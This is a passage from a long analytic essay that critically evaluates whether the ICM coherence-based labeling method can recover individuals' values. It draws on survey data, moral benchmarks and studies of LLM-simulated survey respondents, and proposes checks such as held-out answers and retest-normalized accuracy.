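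The advantage of ICM's labels over equally accurate ones may be smaller than reported. According to the main text, it was roughly eight points on both survey datasets, and on GlobalOpinionQA the equally accurate labels were no better than no examples. But the appendix gives 67.0% for the equally accurate labels on GlobalOpinionQA, which is 4.7 points below ICM and 3.1 points above the chatbot without examples. The gap between ICM and no examples is 7.8 points, so the eight points in the main text may come from the wrong comparison. In the four parts of the dataset, ICM's advantage over the equally accurate labels was 4.2, 8.5, 0 and 6.2 points. The direction of the effect is convincing because it recurs across so many models and datasets, but on GlobalOpinionQA the effect is closer to five points than to eight.

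The coherent labels may also have been more accurate in a way that the score does not measure. A label that differs from the most common answer counts as one mistake, whether the country split 55 to 45 on the question or 90% agreed. If a survey had ten yes-or-no questions, five of each kind, a sensible model that made two mistakes would probably make them on the close questions, and its labels would then match 70.5% of people's answers. If the two mistakes were random, and one fell on a close question and the other on a lopsided one, the labels would match only 63.5%. Both sets of labels would score 80%, but the second would describe the country much less accurately.

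Some of the apparent benefit of coherence may come from the coherent set having its mistakes where they do the least harm. Mahbub and colleagues could check this by matching the two sets on the share of people who agree with each label, instead of on the number of correct labels. If the coherent set still did better, coherence would matter in its own right.

### Questions about majorities are questions of fact

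In the survey tests, ICM labelled claims about people's opinions rather than the opinions themselves. One such claim was "The majority of people from Brazil would answer this question as: 'Should'", where the question was whether women should have equal rights with men. Anyone can check this claim against the survey, so a Brazilian who supports equal rights and one who opposes them ought to give it the same label.

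These claims are therefore more like claims about the rainfall in Boston than like Ruth's opinions. Journalists, pollsters and scholars have written a great deal about what Republicans or Germans think, and the opinions of real Republicans and Germans influenced what they wrote. So there is good reason to expect a coherent set of labels to be mostly accurate. The results are useful because they show that base models contain a lot of information about public opinion and that ICM can extract it.

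But the results cannot support the bolder claim that a specification of values gets its validity from mutual consistency. The survey made each gold label correct, whether or not it fitted with the others. Correct labels about majorities can even contradict one another when every member of the group is consistent. Suppose that a government can pay for new spending only by raising taxes or borrowing, and that a group has three members:

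| | Spend more? | Raise taxes? | Borrow more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cara | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority answers, taken together, favor spending more without paying for it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A search that allowed only consistent answers would have to get at least one of the three majorities wrong, so consistency is a less natural standard for a group than for a person.

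The wording creates a smaller problem when a question has three options. If 40% of a country choose one answer, 35% another and 25% the third, no answer has a majority, so all three claims are false as written. The gold label for the first claim is still "true" because that answer is the most common, so a model that correctly labels this claim false is marked wrong.

Mahbub and colleagues also left out questions with five-point scales, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". ICM needs answers that clearly exclude one another, and both merging the five points into two and keeping all five gave unbalanced groups. But these scales let people take a middle position or say how strongly they hold an opinion. Without them, the results can't show whether a country favours a policy mildly or passionately.

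Finally, none of the comparisons included a baseline that gives every country the same answer. If most countries share the same most common answer on most questions, a model could do well on GlobalOpinionQA without knowing much about how opinions in Jordan differ from those in Japan. We would need that baseline's score to judge how much of the 71.7% reflects knowledge of particular countries.

### Why a group is easier to predict than its members

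Predicting what most Republicans think is much easier than predicting what one Republican thinks, because individual differences largely cancel out in a group. Suppose each of 101 people has a 60% chance of saying yes to a question, independently of the others. A majority will say yes about 98% of the time, so someone who always predicts "yes" will be right about the majority that often, but right about any one person only 60% of the time.

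A group's majority answer can be stable and easy to predict even when most members have no view to recover. If 20 people in 100 firmly say yes and the other 80 each toss a coin, about 60 will say yes.

A full set of majority answers can also match almost nobody's views. Suppose 60% of a group gives the majority answer to each of ten unrelated questions. About 0.6% of the group (.6¹⁰) would give the majority answer to all ten. Real opinions are somewhat related, so the true share would be higher, but it falls as the links between issues weaken.

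Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) show in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* how hard it is to predict an individual's answers. They used the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about subjects such as religion, trust and politics. For each of 800 people, they gave language models up to 200 of the person's answers and asked the models to predict others. GPT-4o got 54.8% right with no information about the person, 60.3% with only demographic facts and 63.5% with 200 answers. Llama 3.1 70B, the model in Mahbub and colleagues' main test, got 63.7%.

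By comparison, always giving the most common answer in the worldwide sample was right 65.0% of the time, and none of the ten models beat that. The models were from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but the data clearly held more information than the 2024 models used. Jiang and colleagues got 73.7% right by finding the survey respondents whose answers most resembled a person's and taking the majority view among them. About a quarter of people's answers still differed from that majority view.

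Mahbub and colleagues' 81.9% for American political groups therefore does not mean that ICM would be right about 82% of Ruth's opinions if she were a Republican or a Democrat. They list modelling individual users as future work.

### The tests on moral judgements

Alizadeh and colleagues ran ICM on four base models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. They used three sources of moral questions, each with a different definition of a correct answer.

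#### Everyday rules and their opposites

The Norm Bank is a large collection of moral judgements that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) assembled for *Can Machines Learn Morality?*. It includes yes-or-no claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". ICM labelled a sample of these claims with at least 81% accuracy for every model. It was more accurate than chatbots asked directly, and at least as accurate as models trained on human labels.

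Labelling these claims mostly requires telling a familiar rule from its opposite. Paid workers had written rules of thumb about everyday situations, for example that it's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues marked each rule as correct. They then reversed its judgement, largely automatically, to say that it's wrong to turn down such trips, and marked that claim as incorrect. The labels were meant to show whether "general society" would agree with each claim. Base models should be good at telling the two apart, since people write down ordinary rules of politeness far more often than their opposites.

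ICM's 81% is also well below what is possible. Delphi, a model that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained on about 400,000 of these claims, got 98% of new ones right. Alizadeh and colleagues used a sample of only 2,024, so the Norm Bank is another case where ICM matched human labels when there were few of them.

Alizadeh and colleagues also ran a larger test. ICM labelled 4,000 claims, a reward model trained on those labels labelled the rest of a set of about 199,000, and a final reward model learned from the whole set. The final model's accuracy was between 71% and 75%, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels. A chatbot trained with the ICM-based reward model won 71.7% of comparisons against one trained with the human-labelled reward model. This win rate is hard to interpret because they do not say who or what judged the comparisons.

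#### Questions on which people already agreed

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples. Alizadeh and colleagues tested ICM on four of its five categories. ICM did best on commonsense morality, where a typical item asks whether feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat was clearly wrong. Accuracy there rose from 65% to 86% for the smaller Llama model and from 67% to 96% for Mistral. On questions about duties and justice, accuracy rose from about 58% to 80% for the smaller Llama model and reached 94% for the larger. On utilitarianism, where the model judges which of two situations is more pleasant, accuracy reached only 60% for the smaller Llama model and 82% for the larger.

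Hendrycks and colleagues built ETHICS from cases on which people agree, avoiding divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. For commonsense morality, justice and duties, five people relabelled each example, and the researchers kept it only if at least four of them agreed. They took longer stories from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether somebody behaved badly, keeping only those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. For utilitarianism, they required only a majority of seven people.

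We can calculate that a question survives the rule of four in five about 98% of the time if 95% of people would give the same answer, 74% of the time if 80% would, and 38% of the time if people are evenly split. So the rule lets some contested questions through with what amounts to a random label, but it removes them much more often than it removes uncontested ones.

This was a reasonable way to build a benchmark, because it is hard to mark an answer wrong when half the population would give it. But it limits what high accuracy can show about values. When nearly everyone agrees, the most common answer is usually also the answer a given person would repeat and the one that person would accept on reflection. A method that found any of the three would do well, so we can't tell from the test which one ICM has found. We also can't tell whether ICM replaces unusual opinions with common ones, because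 the benchmark leaves out most of the questions on which many people hold unusual opinions.

Canavan and colleagues similarly argue that the results of unsupervised methods in general can look too good when every test question has an answer the model can settle on.

Hendrycks and colleagues kept about 1,000 contentious stories, on which users had split roughly evenly, in a separate set without gold labels. They used this set to test whether a model's uncertainty could distinguish contentious stories from clear ones. The three models they tested scored between 56% and 69%, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation 100%. Those models date from before 2020 and are tiny by current standards. Even so, ICM would need to pass this kind of test to be trusted with disputed questions, and Alizadeh and colleagues did not run it.

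A Japanese version of the benchmark suggests a link between how much people agree and how well ICM does. In *JETHICS*, Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) measured agreement between people's judgements on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was .74 for commonsense morality and .18 for utilitarianism. They attributed the low figure to people's different ideas of well-being. On the English version, ICM also did best on commonsense morality and worst on utilitarianism.

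The pattern is suggestive, but there are other explanations. Alizadeh and colleagues think utilitarian questions are harder because they require weighing up consequences. The model's capability also matters. When Takeshita and Rzepka also removed the items on which people were split, GPT-4o got 93% of the remaining utilitarian questions right, which suggests that a capable model can predict even these judgements when people mostly agree on them.

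#### Statements about human rights

The final test measured bias against particular groups. It combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups, such as homeless people, Muslims or people from Norway, to make 8,094 statements. Each had two versions, one about the present ("women have the right to equal pay for equal work") and one about how things should be ("women should have the right to equal pay for equal work"). Failing to affirm the right counted as an error. The error rate was 11.97% for base models, 9.85% for chatbots and 4.1% for ICM's labels.

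A search for mutually predictable labels has an advantage on this test because the correct answer hardly varies. All 38 of the "should" statements are true for every group, so a program that always answered "true" would make no mistakes on them. The test rewards ICM's tendency to give similar items the same label, which ruined its results on chatbot replies when there were no rules against contradiction. The low error rate shows that ICM treats groups evenly, which is desirable, but it doesn't show that its labels reflect any moral reasoning.

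The statements about the present can also penalise accurate answers. One is that people in a given group "are arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled", and the test counts denial as the correct answer for every group, including people from North Korea. A model's output that affirms the statement for North Koreans may be accurate but is still scored as biased. All the models made fewer errors on the "should" versions. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that models have learned people's aspirations against bias, but some of the difference may arise because "should" removes the factual question.

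### What a test on individuals would need

To test whether ICM can recover a person's values, researchers would have to use items about that person's own views. For example, they could replace the question of whether most Republicans favour cutting immigration with the question of whether Ruth does, and use her own answer to determine the correct label.

ICM would also need some of each person's answers, with others held back for the test. If its only input is that Ruth is a Republican, the best it can do is predict the most common Republican answer to each question. If those answers match 70% of Republicans' opinions on average, no method limited to that input can score higher than 70%.

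The results would then need to be compared with simple alternatives, because high accuracy is easy to achieve when many people give the same answer. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested digital twins, which are simulations of individual people. Twins built from a great deal of personal information reached an accuracy of .748, but random guessing reached .629 on the same measure, and simulations using only demographic facts did about as well as the full ones. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found much the same with personality questionnaires, where many models had low average error because their answers stayed close to what people in general would say.

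Total accuracy can also hide whether a method has learned anything about the person. Suppose again that 70% of answers match the group's most common one. Always predicting the common answer scores 70% but gets every dissenting answer wrong. A method that gets 80% of the common answers and 47% of the dissenting ones right also scores about 70%, but it has learned something about who dissents and where. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on dissenting answers separately.

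They could also check whether the predicted answers vary as much between people as real answers do. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found that answers from simulated members of a survey panel had less than 70% of the variance of the real answers. Simulations that miss this much variation probably make people too alike, even if their average answers are right.

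A fair test should also account for the fact that people do not always repeat their own answers. Park and colleagues divided their simulations' accuracy by the rate at which participants matched their own answers two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that simulations based on interviews reached .83 on this scale, and that adding survey answers raised this to .86. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives a similar figure of about .88 for twins based on more than 500 answers per person. For comparison, Park and colleagues' simulations reached .74 with demographic facts alone.

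Such a test would have to include many people. With 40 held-back answers and a true accuracy of 70%, the score for one person would typically be off by about seven points, which is larger than most of the differences between methods in these studies. We could not tell from Ruth's results alone whether ICM's labels were better than a guess based on her party.

The tests should include contested questions, five-point scales and a "no opinion" option, because a method that reproduces common views is most likely to go wrong on these. ICM would also need a way to leave an item blank, since Ruth, for example, may have no view on the trade treaty.

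## Finding what the search removed or invented

A set of labels can match a group's majority opinions and still contradict much of what one member said. Suppose again that Ruth votes for a conservative party. One researcher has a model relabel her seven questions, telling it only how she votes. Another repairs her answers by dropping as few as possible, with a rule that both questions about the poor must get the same answer. The relabelled answers in the table are invented, but such a voter might typically give them.

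| Question | Ruth's answers | Relabelled | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| More spending on health? | Yes, Yes | No | Yes |
| Higher taxes? | No, No | No | No |
| Cut immigration? | Yes, No | Yes | Yes or No |
| Trade treaty? | Favour, Oppose | Favour | Favour or Oppose |
| Support abortion rights? | Yes, Yes | No | Yes |
| More spending on "welfare"? | No | No | Yes or No |
| More spending on "assistance to the poor"? | Yes | No | Same as for "welfare" |

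The repair keeps nine of Ruth's twelve answers, a Houtman–Maks score of .75. It can do this in eight ways, because her answers on immigration, the treaty and the poor are each tied. The relabelling agrees with only five of her answers, and it shows no ties.

These counts don't measure how much was lost, because a changed answer may correct a slip or override something Ruth meant. Each kind of mistaken change has its own warning sign.

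### A view on the treaty that Ruth may not have

Ruth favoured the treaty once and opposed it once. If she has no view on it, both methods still assign her one. The repair method gives some sign of this, because two equally good repairs give opposite answers, but the relabelling method returns only "favour".

This kind of person seems to be too rare among simulated people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) described 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries to two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Each description had 31 facts from the person's own survey answers: their country, nine facts about their circumstances, and how much they cared about 21 things such as tradition or equal treatment. The models then answered 15 other survey questions as that person. Asked how interested they were in politics, 20.1% of the real people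 said "not at all", compared with 0.1% of the simulated ones. The models chose "quite interested" 80% and 89% of the time, while 33% of the real people did.

For 1,000 of the personas, Suchecki and Florès withheld the three facts that had best predicted GPT-5-mini's answers to each question. The answers became more uniform, with the most common option rising from 45% to 55% of the total. Giving the usual answer when information is missing is a reasonable way to avoid large errors, but nothing in the output showed which answers had become guesses.

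The model's own confidence may not be a reliable warning either. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims and measured how far each method's scores spread between "true" and "false". If a method were equally sure of both kinds of item, maths would account for half of the spread. It accounted for less than 60% with every method that worked without correct labels for the task (they did not test ICM), even though some of these methods were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

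A better check is to add a few invented policies to the list, such as the Public Affairs Act that survey researchers made up. Nobody has a considered view on these, so the search invents any label it gives them. If it labels them as confidently as it labels the treaty, we can't tell from the treaty's label whether Ruth has an opinion on it. Lower confidence on the invented policies wouldn't prove that she has one, since the model may have been trained on more text about real treaties.

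### One wording wins

Ruth opposes spending more on "welfare" and supports spending more on "assistance to the poor". Once a rule says that the two questions must have the same answer, one of her answers has to change, and the repair has no basis for choosing which. ICM chooses whichever pair of labels scores higher, which for a conservative voter is probably "no" to both. It might give this answer even without the rule, because its input didn't show that Ruth distinguished between the two.

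The choice may depend on which facts the researcher happened to mention. In Suchecki and Florès's study, the models relied heavily on facts that sounded like the question. When the question was whether the government should reduce differences in income, how much a person valued equal treatment accounted for 67% of what the persona explained in GPT-5-mini's answers and 48% in Gemini's, but only 14% in people's own answers, where their country mattered most. If the researcher had described Ruth as caring about helping others and left out her party, the same search might well have produced "yes" for both questions.

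A researcher can therefore repeat the search with a different but equally accurate description of Ruth. If the labels for both questions flip together, they reflect the description more than what she said.

In a large sample, checking whether a known gap has disappeared can reveal what the search removed. One such gap is the difference in support for "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" in the General Social Survey. If the search's labels for the same people showed equal support for both, the search would have replaced people's answers to one wording with their answers to the other, and the level of support would suggest which answers it kept.

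### A mixed view becomes a side

If Ruth's considerations are split 60–40 in favour of cutting immigration, both methods lose the split, because each reports just one side.

One sign of this loss is that the labels vary less than the person's own answers would. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 37 language models with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work. The models answered the questionnaire as 100 of these employees, using up to eleven facts about each, such as age, job and employer size. For 30 people, 31 of the models repeated the questionnaire 20 times per person. Their median retest reliability was .87, compared with a published figure of .78 for people.

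Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė point out that answering consistently isn't the same as answering like a human. High reliability is usually good in a questionnaire, but it can be a fault when the respondent has mixed feelings. If Ruth says yes 60% of the time and the search returns yes every time, the search has made her view look more settled than it is.

Making the model more random would not restore the mixture. Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini the same questions three times for each of 1,000 of the personas. The variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among people that the persona left unexplained. There is also no reason to expect more random variation for people who are torn than for people who have made up their minds.

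When a question offers more than two options, strong opinions can instead become mild ones. The simulated employees chose the ends of the scale less often than real employees did, and the midpoint more often. A simulated employee's answers typically varied by 0.79 points across the questions, compared with 1.19 for a real employee's.

### A stable but unusual combination disappears

Ruth said yes twice to health spending and twice to abortion rights. Nothing else she said contradicts these answers, so the repair keeps them. The relabelling changes her answers on both issues because conservative voters seldom give them.

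A search that only removes noise should mainly change answers that people themselves change when asked again. If everyone has an opinion and misreports it 18% of the time, correcting only these errors would overwrite about one repeated answer in twenty. Ruth's relabelling overwrites two of the three answers she repeated.

One person is too few to judge by, but this rate would be a useful test across a few hundred people. The test is weaker if many people answer at random, because some will repeat an answer by chance, and overwriting those answers does no harm. Using only answers people have given four or five times would remove most of those cases.

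#### How much the persona decides

Few surveys ask the same question several times. When each person has answered only once, we can instead check whether a description of people explains more of the labels than of their real answers. This check was the main purpose of Suchecki and Florès's study. The first two rows of the table are shares of the variation in people's own answers, so the models' figures need not add up to 100%.

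| | People | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation that the persona explains | 19% | 62% | 47% |
| Variation that the persona leaves unexplained | 81% | 26% | 15% |
| Effective number of dimensions in 15 questions | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answers | | .28 | .26 |

The models answered as though the 31 facts determined most of a person's answers, but for real people they determine rather little. The models also used the facts poorly. A simple regression on the same 31 facts, fitted to other people's real answers, gave predictions that correlated at .44 with what a person said, so missing information can't fully explain the low correlations of .28 and .26.

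Noise in people's answers explains some of the gap between 19% and the models' figures, because no description can predict random mistakes. But noise could explain the whole gap only if more than three quarters of the variation in a typical answer were error. Even if reliability were only .4, as in Converse's panel, the persona would explain .19 / .4 = 48% of the variation in people's underlying attitudes. For GPT-5-mini, the figure is 88% after correcting for its own variation between runs.

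Some of the missing variation must be real opinion. In the American survey that Lauderdale and colleagues analysed, instability accounted for 45% of the variation in answers. If the same were true in Europe, 81 − 45 = 36% of the variation would be stable opinion that the persona doesn't capture, nearly twice as much as it does capture. This is only a rough guide, because the two surveys asked different questions.

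#### How many dimensions are left

The number of dimensions measures how far answers to different questions move together. With 15 questions, it is

15 / (1 + 14 × the average squared correlation between questions).

The number of dimensions would be 15 if no answer helped predict any other, and 1 if all the answers were perfectly correlated. People's 9.7 dimensions correspond to a typical correlation of .20 between answers to two questions, while the models' figures correspond to .38 and .36. We would expect this kind of excess coherence when a few facts about a person determine many answers.

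The evidence here is weaker than the evidence for the persona's influence, because noise also weakens correlations. If half of the variation in people's answers were noise, their underlying attitudes would correlate at about .40, and the difference between people and the models would disappear. Suchecki and Florès treat noise as a problem for the first comparison but not for this one, where it seems to matter at least as much.

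#### Divisions between groups that do not exist

A search can also invent a pattern across a whole population. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, asked four models to answer as respondents to the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' actual confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. Someone who saw only the simulated answers would conclude that Americans were sharply divided over banks along political lines.

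Chen and colleagues found this exaggeration in nearly every combination of question and group they examined, and the larger models were at least as prone to it as the smallest. Relying so heavily on group membership didn't help the models predict individuals. On American attitudes, they did no better than a table listing the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On the World Values Survey, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the best simple method.

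### Separate attitudes that merge into one

Many questionnaires measure several related attitudes, each with its own set of questions. One questionnaire in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study divides engagement at work into vigour, dedication and absorption. These three should be related but distinct, since a person can be absorbed in their work without feeling energetic.

A standard test checks whether answers to questions about two different attitudes correlate almost as strongly as answers to questions about the same attitude. If so, the questionnaire isn't really measuring separate attitudes. By the usual threshold, real employees' answers failed to separate 33% of the pairs of attitudes, while simulated employees' answers failed to separate 67% on average. In a factor analysis, a single general factor also accounted for more of the models' answers than of people's on all four questionnaires.

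This is easy to miss when measuring how similar the two sets of answers are. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the loadings from factor analyses of the real and simulated answers, using a measure on which 1 means the same pattern. They then shuffled the questions at random to see how high the measure would be by chance.

| Questionnaire | Average similarity | Similarity by chance | Models that beat chance |
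|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | .83 | .37 | 30 of 37 |
| Engagement at work | .86 | .76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | .80 | .71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | .77 | .73 | 16 of 37 |

The highest similarity, .86, is much less impressive than the .83 for work performance because chance alone produces .76 on the questionnaire with the higher score. On work performance, the seven models that did not beat chance were ones for which the factor analysis gave no usable result. So the models reproduced the structure of the work performance questionnaire, and the merging was not total.

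Excess coherence also makes simulated answers look better on some common checks of quality. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to the questions on a scale correlate, was higher for the models than for people in 79% of comparisons. Anyone who judged validity by internal consistency would often prefer the simulated employees to the real ones. This is a serious problem for the claim that mutual consistency makes a specification of values valid.

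The models also invented relationships between attitudes. The researchers picked seven indirect effects, in which one attitude affects a second through a third, because none was detectable among the real employees. Four of the seven were significant in the models' combined answers. Combining many models makes small effects easier to detect, but a typical single model still produced two of the seven, even though it simulated fewer employees than the real sample contained.

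Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) reached the same main conclusion in *Probable but Not Valid*, a follow-up with newer models and corrected scoring. In five of ten product lines, the newest model resembled the real sample less than an earlier one did, and it was not clearly better in any line. The facts in the profiles were also of very little use in predicting how an individual would answer. A regression on them improved by only 1.0% on the simplest forecast, which was how often other employees chose each option.

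### How far these results apply to ICM

These studies prompted models to answer as a person described to them, and none ran ICM. The errors could be smaller or larger with ICM, and there are arguments for both.

The best reason to expect smaller errors from ICM is that it uses base models. Suchecki and Florès cite work by Grief-Albert and colleagues on an American panel, in which base models reproduced the distribution of opinion better than the same models did after further training. The simulated Europeans' unusually strong interest in politics may come partly from that training, which tends to push answers towards socially desirable ones. If so, ICM might avoid this bias.

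Suchecki and Florès asked each question in a separate conversation, so the models couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. The answers still correlated too strongly. ICM shows the model all the other labels and favours a new label that fits them, which should make the answers correlate even more strongly.

The persona also determines more of the result in ICM. The 31 facts at least distinguished most of the 14,000 Europeans from one another. If a researcher gives ICM only a party or a country, the persona explains practically all the variation in the labels, and we can know this from the design alone.

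Supplying some of Ruth's own answers would help distinguish her from other conservative voters, but it may not be enough. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that showing the models complete sets of real people's answers did not close the gap with the human sample. Fixing several of Ruth's labels before the search would be a stronger intervention, but nobody in these studies tried it.

The published survey tests of ICM are little help here because they checked labels for groups rather than individuals. Mahbub and colleagues also left out Americans whose party affiliation was "Other", because they could not define a consistent persona for them. These people may be among the most likely to combine opinions in unusual ways.

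ICM probably makes the same kinds of errors, but we can't tell from these studies how large they are. Someone could measure their size by running ICM on the same European respondents, with some of each person's answers as fixed labels, and recalculating the figures in Suchecki and Florès's table.

### A taste the model cannot guess

The experiment with the sun-loving reader, in which ICM did no better than guessing, is the only direct test of what ICM does with a personal preference. Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems and kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and that poem was always the right answer.

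The preference in this test is fully consistent. It never changes, and one word decides every case without exception. ICM missed it because nothing in its input indicated it, not because the person's values were noisy or contradictory.

A better search would not necessarily have found it. Labels that followed the sun rule might score quite well, since a model could work out the rule from the other labelled pairs. But labels that followed a preference for poems about the sea, or for poems that *don't* mention the sun, might score just as well, so the score can't be used to tell which rule is the reader's.

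The reader can't tell from the labels alone whether the search is guessing, but can find out by comparing them with a few of their own choices. If the search is guessing, its labels will match the reader's choices on about 10 of 20 pairs, with only about a 2% chance of matching on 15 or more. If it had found the sun rule, they would match on nearly all 20.

#### Finding a different rule from the one requested

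A search can also settle on a rule the researcher did not ask for. Wen and colleagues describe mutual predictability as rewarding labels that all reflect a single concept. For maths problems, they want that concept to be correctness, and the model usually finds it. Ruth's opinions don't reflect a single concept, and the easiest one to impose on them is her party.

Labels can end up following political leaning in this way even when the prompt asks for something else. When Canavan and colleagues asked for the factual accuracy of public statements, almost every method's labels matched political leaning better than accuracy. The same was true of every method when they asked for political leaning, so the instruction made little difference to which of the two the labels matched better. They used a fairly small model for this test, and a more capable one might follow the instructions better.

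A researcher could therefore test this easily by changing the instruction, running the search once for Ruth, with whatever is known about her, and once for a typical voter of her party. If the two sets of labels are the same, we have learned nothing about Ruth beyond what we knew about her party. In the example, her relabelled answers follow the conservative line on all six questions that have one. Of the three answers she repeated, only the one on taxes follows it.

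### When smoothing is good enough

The best defence of a coherence search is that people's answers contain a lot of noise, and many uses don't depend on any one person. Suppose that 80% of a group support a policy, but everyone misreports their opinion 18% of the time. A survey would then find only about 69% support, because supporters outnumber opponents and so make more of the errors. A method that removed these errors could describe the group more accurately than its members' own answers do.

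Suchecki and Florès found some evidence that smoothing works like this. They estimated the expected answer for a person with each set of 31 facts. After they corrected for each model's general tendency to answer too high or too low, the models' answers were closer to this expected answer than the real person's in 57% and 62% of cases.

That comparison makes the models look better than they are, because individual differences move real people's answers away from the expected answer. The average squared distance was .81 for people, .59 for Gemini and .43 for GPT-5-mini. A program that gave everyone in the survey the same average answer would have a distance of only about .2, without using any information about individuals. The correlations are better evidence, because that program's answers would show no correlation. The models' answers correlated at .59 and .55 with the expected answers, compared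 with .44 for people's own answers. So the models captured real differences between kinds of people, with less noise than a single answer from each person.

Suchecki and Florès conclude that simulated respondents can be useful for exploring the likely direction of a result, testing survey questions and comparing broad groups, but not for replacing individuals. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, so the conclusion about individuals goes against a commercial interest. Chen and colleagues also found that models reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well.

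Losing Ruth's unusual combination of opinions may do no harm if a chatbot only has to describe what most Republicans think. ICM's good results on majority opinions are relevant evidence for that use. But even claims about groups need checking against a survey. More than half of the Europeans said they were hardly or not at all interested in politics, compared with 5% and 8% of the simulated answers, so the models were wrong about the majority. Models can also be wrong about differences between groups. Chen and colleagues calculated that a product team relying on the models would have chosen the wrong group of customers in half of the American cases.

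Other group-level uses depend on minorities as well as majorities. If 30% of conservative voters support abortion rights, a search that labels each of them "no" erases that 30%. Keeping the model's probabilities instead of rounding them to labels would avoid some of this loss. In their follow-up, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested models that give a probability for every point on a rating scale. Averaged over all the employees, these probabilities matched the spread of real answers much better than the rounded answers did, although they still predicted individuals poorly. A politician could use such probabilities to estimate how many conservative voters support abortion rights, but would have to ask Ruth whether she is one of them.

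## Checking the recovered values with the people concerned

If a researcher shows Ruth the labels from a search, her later answers may reflect them. The researcher should therefore collect everything needed to judge the search before running it.

1. Offer "no opinion" and "undecided" as separate answers to every question. Otherwise some people will take a side because the interviewer seems to expect one, as they did on invented laws. The risk is that people with a real view choose "no opinion" to save effort.
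2. Repeat the questions a few weeks later. The share of answers a person repeats gives a standard for judging the search. The step fails if people remember their first answers or have since changed their minds.
3. Ask the important questions in two wordings, on different days. A model can't do this step for the person. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that simulated people built on three DeepSeek models were equally cautious whether a problem described gains or losses. The step fails if the two wordings really ask different things.
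4. Hold out some of the answers at random, so that the search can be tested on them. Two versions of one question must stay together, or the search could copy the answer from one to the other. For the same reason, Park and colleagues removed test questions that overlapped with what their simulations already knew about a person.
5. Run the search on the remaining answers, with a penalty for changing them. Try several starting points and several accurate descriptions of the person. The search may still remove real opinions or invent new ones, and the next step is there to catch this.
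6. Show the person each changed answer beside the original and ask which one to keep. "Neither" and "it depends" should be among the options. People may agree out of politeness or tiredness.
7. Ask the changed questions again some weeks later, without mentioning what the person accepted. If she returns to her old answer, she probably hadn't meant the change. If she keeps the new one, the search may have found her view or persuaded her.
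8. Leave unresolved questions unlabelled, with a note of the reason. The danger here is that someone later fills the blanks with the most common answer.

None of the published tests of ICM followed these steps with individuals, so the evidence comes from research on one step at a time.

### Scoring the search against a person's own consistency

Suppose Ruth answers 100 questions twice and repeats 80 of her answers. A search run without access to these answers matches 68 of the first set. Dividing 68 by 80 gives a normalized accuracy of .85. The division is meant to allow for Ruth's own inconsistency, since we can hardly expect the search to match her answers more often than she repeats them.

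Park and colleagues' best simulations without extra training used a two-hour interview and survey answers from each person. They matched 72.8% of that person's answers, or .92 of the rate at which people matched their own answers when asked again. But predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone gives a ratio of .75, so a ratio of .85 reflects less knowledge of the individual than it seems to.

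The interviews did not need to be so long. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each transcript at random, accuracy from interviews alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. That is encouraging for a procedure that takes a lot of people's time.

The ratio can't show that any of Ruth's answers was a real opinion, because different kinds of people produce the same figures. The table compares two possible Ruths, assuming that every question is yes or no.

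| | Firm on 60 questions, tosses a coin on 40 | Has a view on all 100, misreports 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Answers she repeats | 80 | 80 |
| Answers the search matches | 68 | 68 |
| Normalized accuracy | .85 | .85 |
| Real opinions the search gets right | 48 of 60 | 73 of 100 |
| Ratio for a search that knows all her opinions | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The last row also shows that the maximum can be above 1. If Ruth has a view on every question but sometimes misstates it, a perfect account of her views would match her first answers more often than her second answers do.

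Even someone with no opinions can get a perfect ratio of 1. If she tosses a coin for every question, she repeats about half her answers, and any set of labels will also match about half. People who react the same way each time to the sound of a treaty's name are just as misleading. It therefore helps to report the two percentages as well as the ratio, and to leave out questions on which the person chose "no opinion".

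Simulations can also have high accuracy but fail to tell people apart. In Zhang and Ma's study, the best simulations matched about 72% of answers across 17 tasks. But across people answering the same item, the correlations between simulated and real answers were mostly below .30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance. A researcher who tests many people should report this correlation too.

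Accuracy on held-out answers also needs to be compared with the accuracy of a forecast that ignores the person, such as one based on how often other people chose each answer. All fourteen probability models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested did worse than that forecast.

### Correcting averages for careless answers

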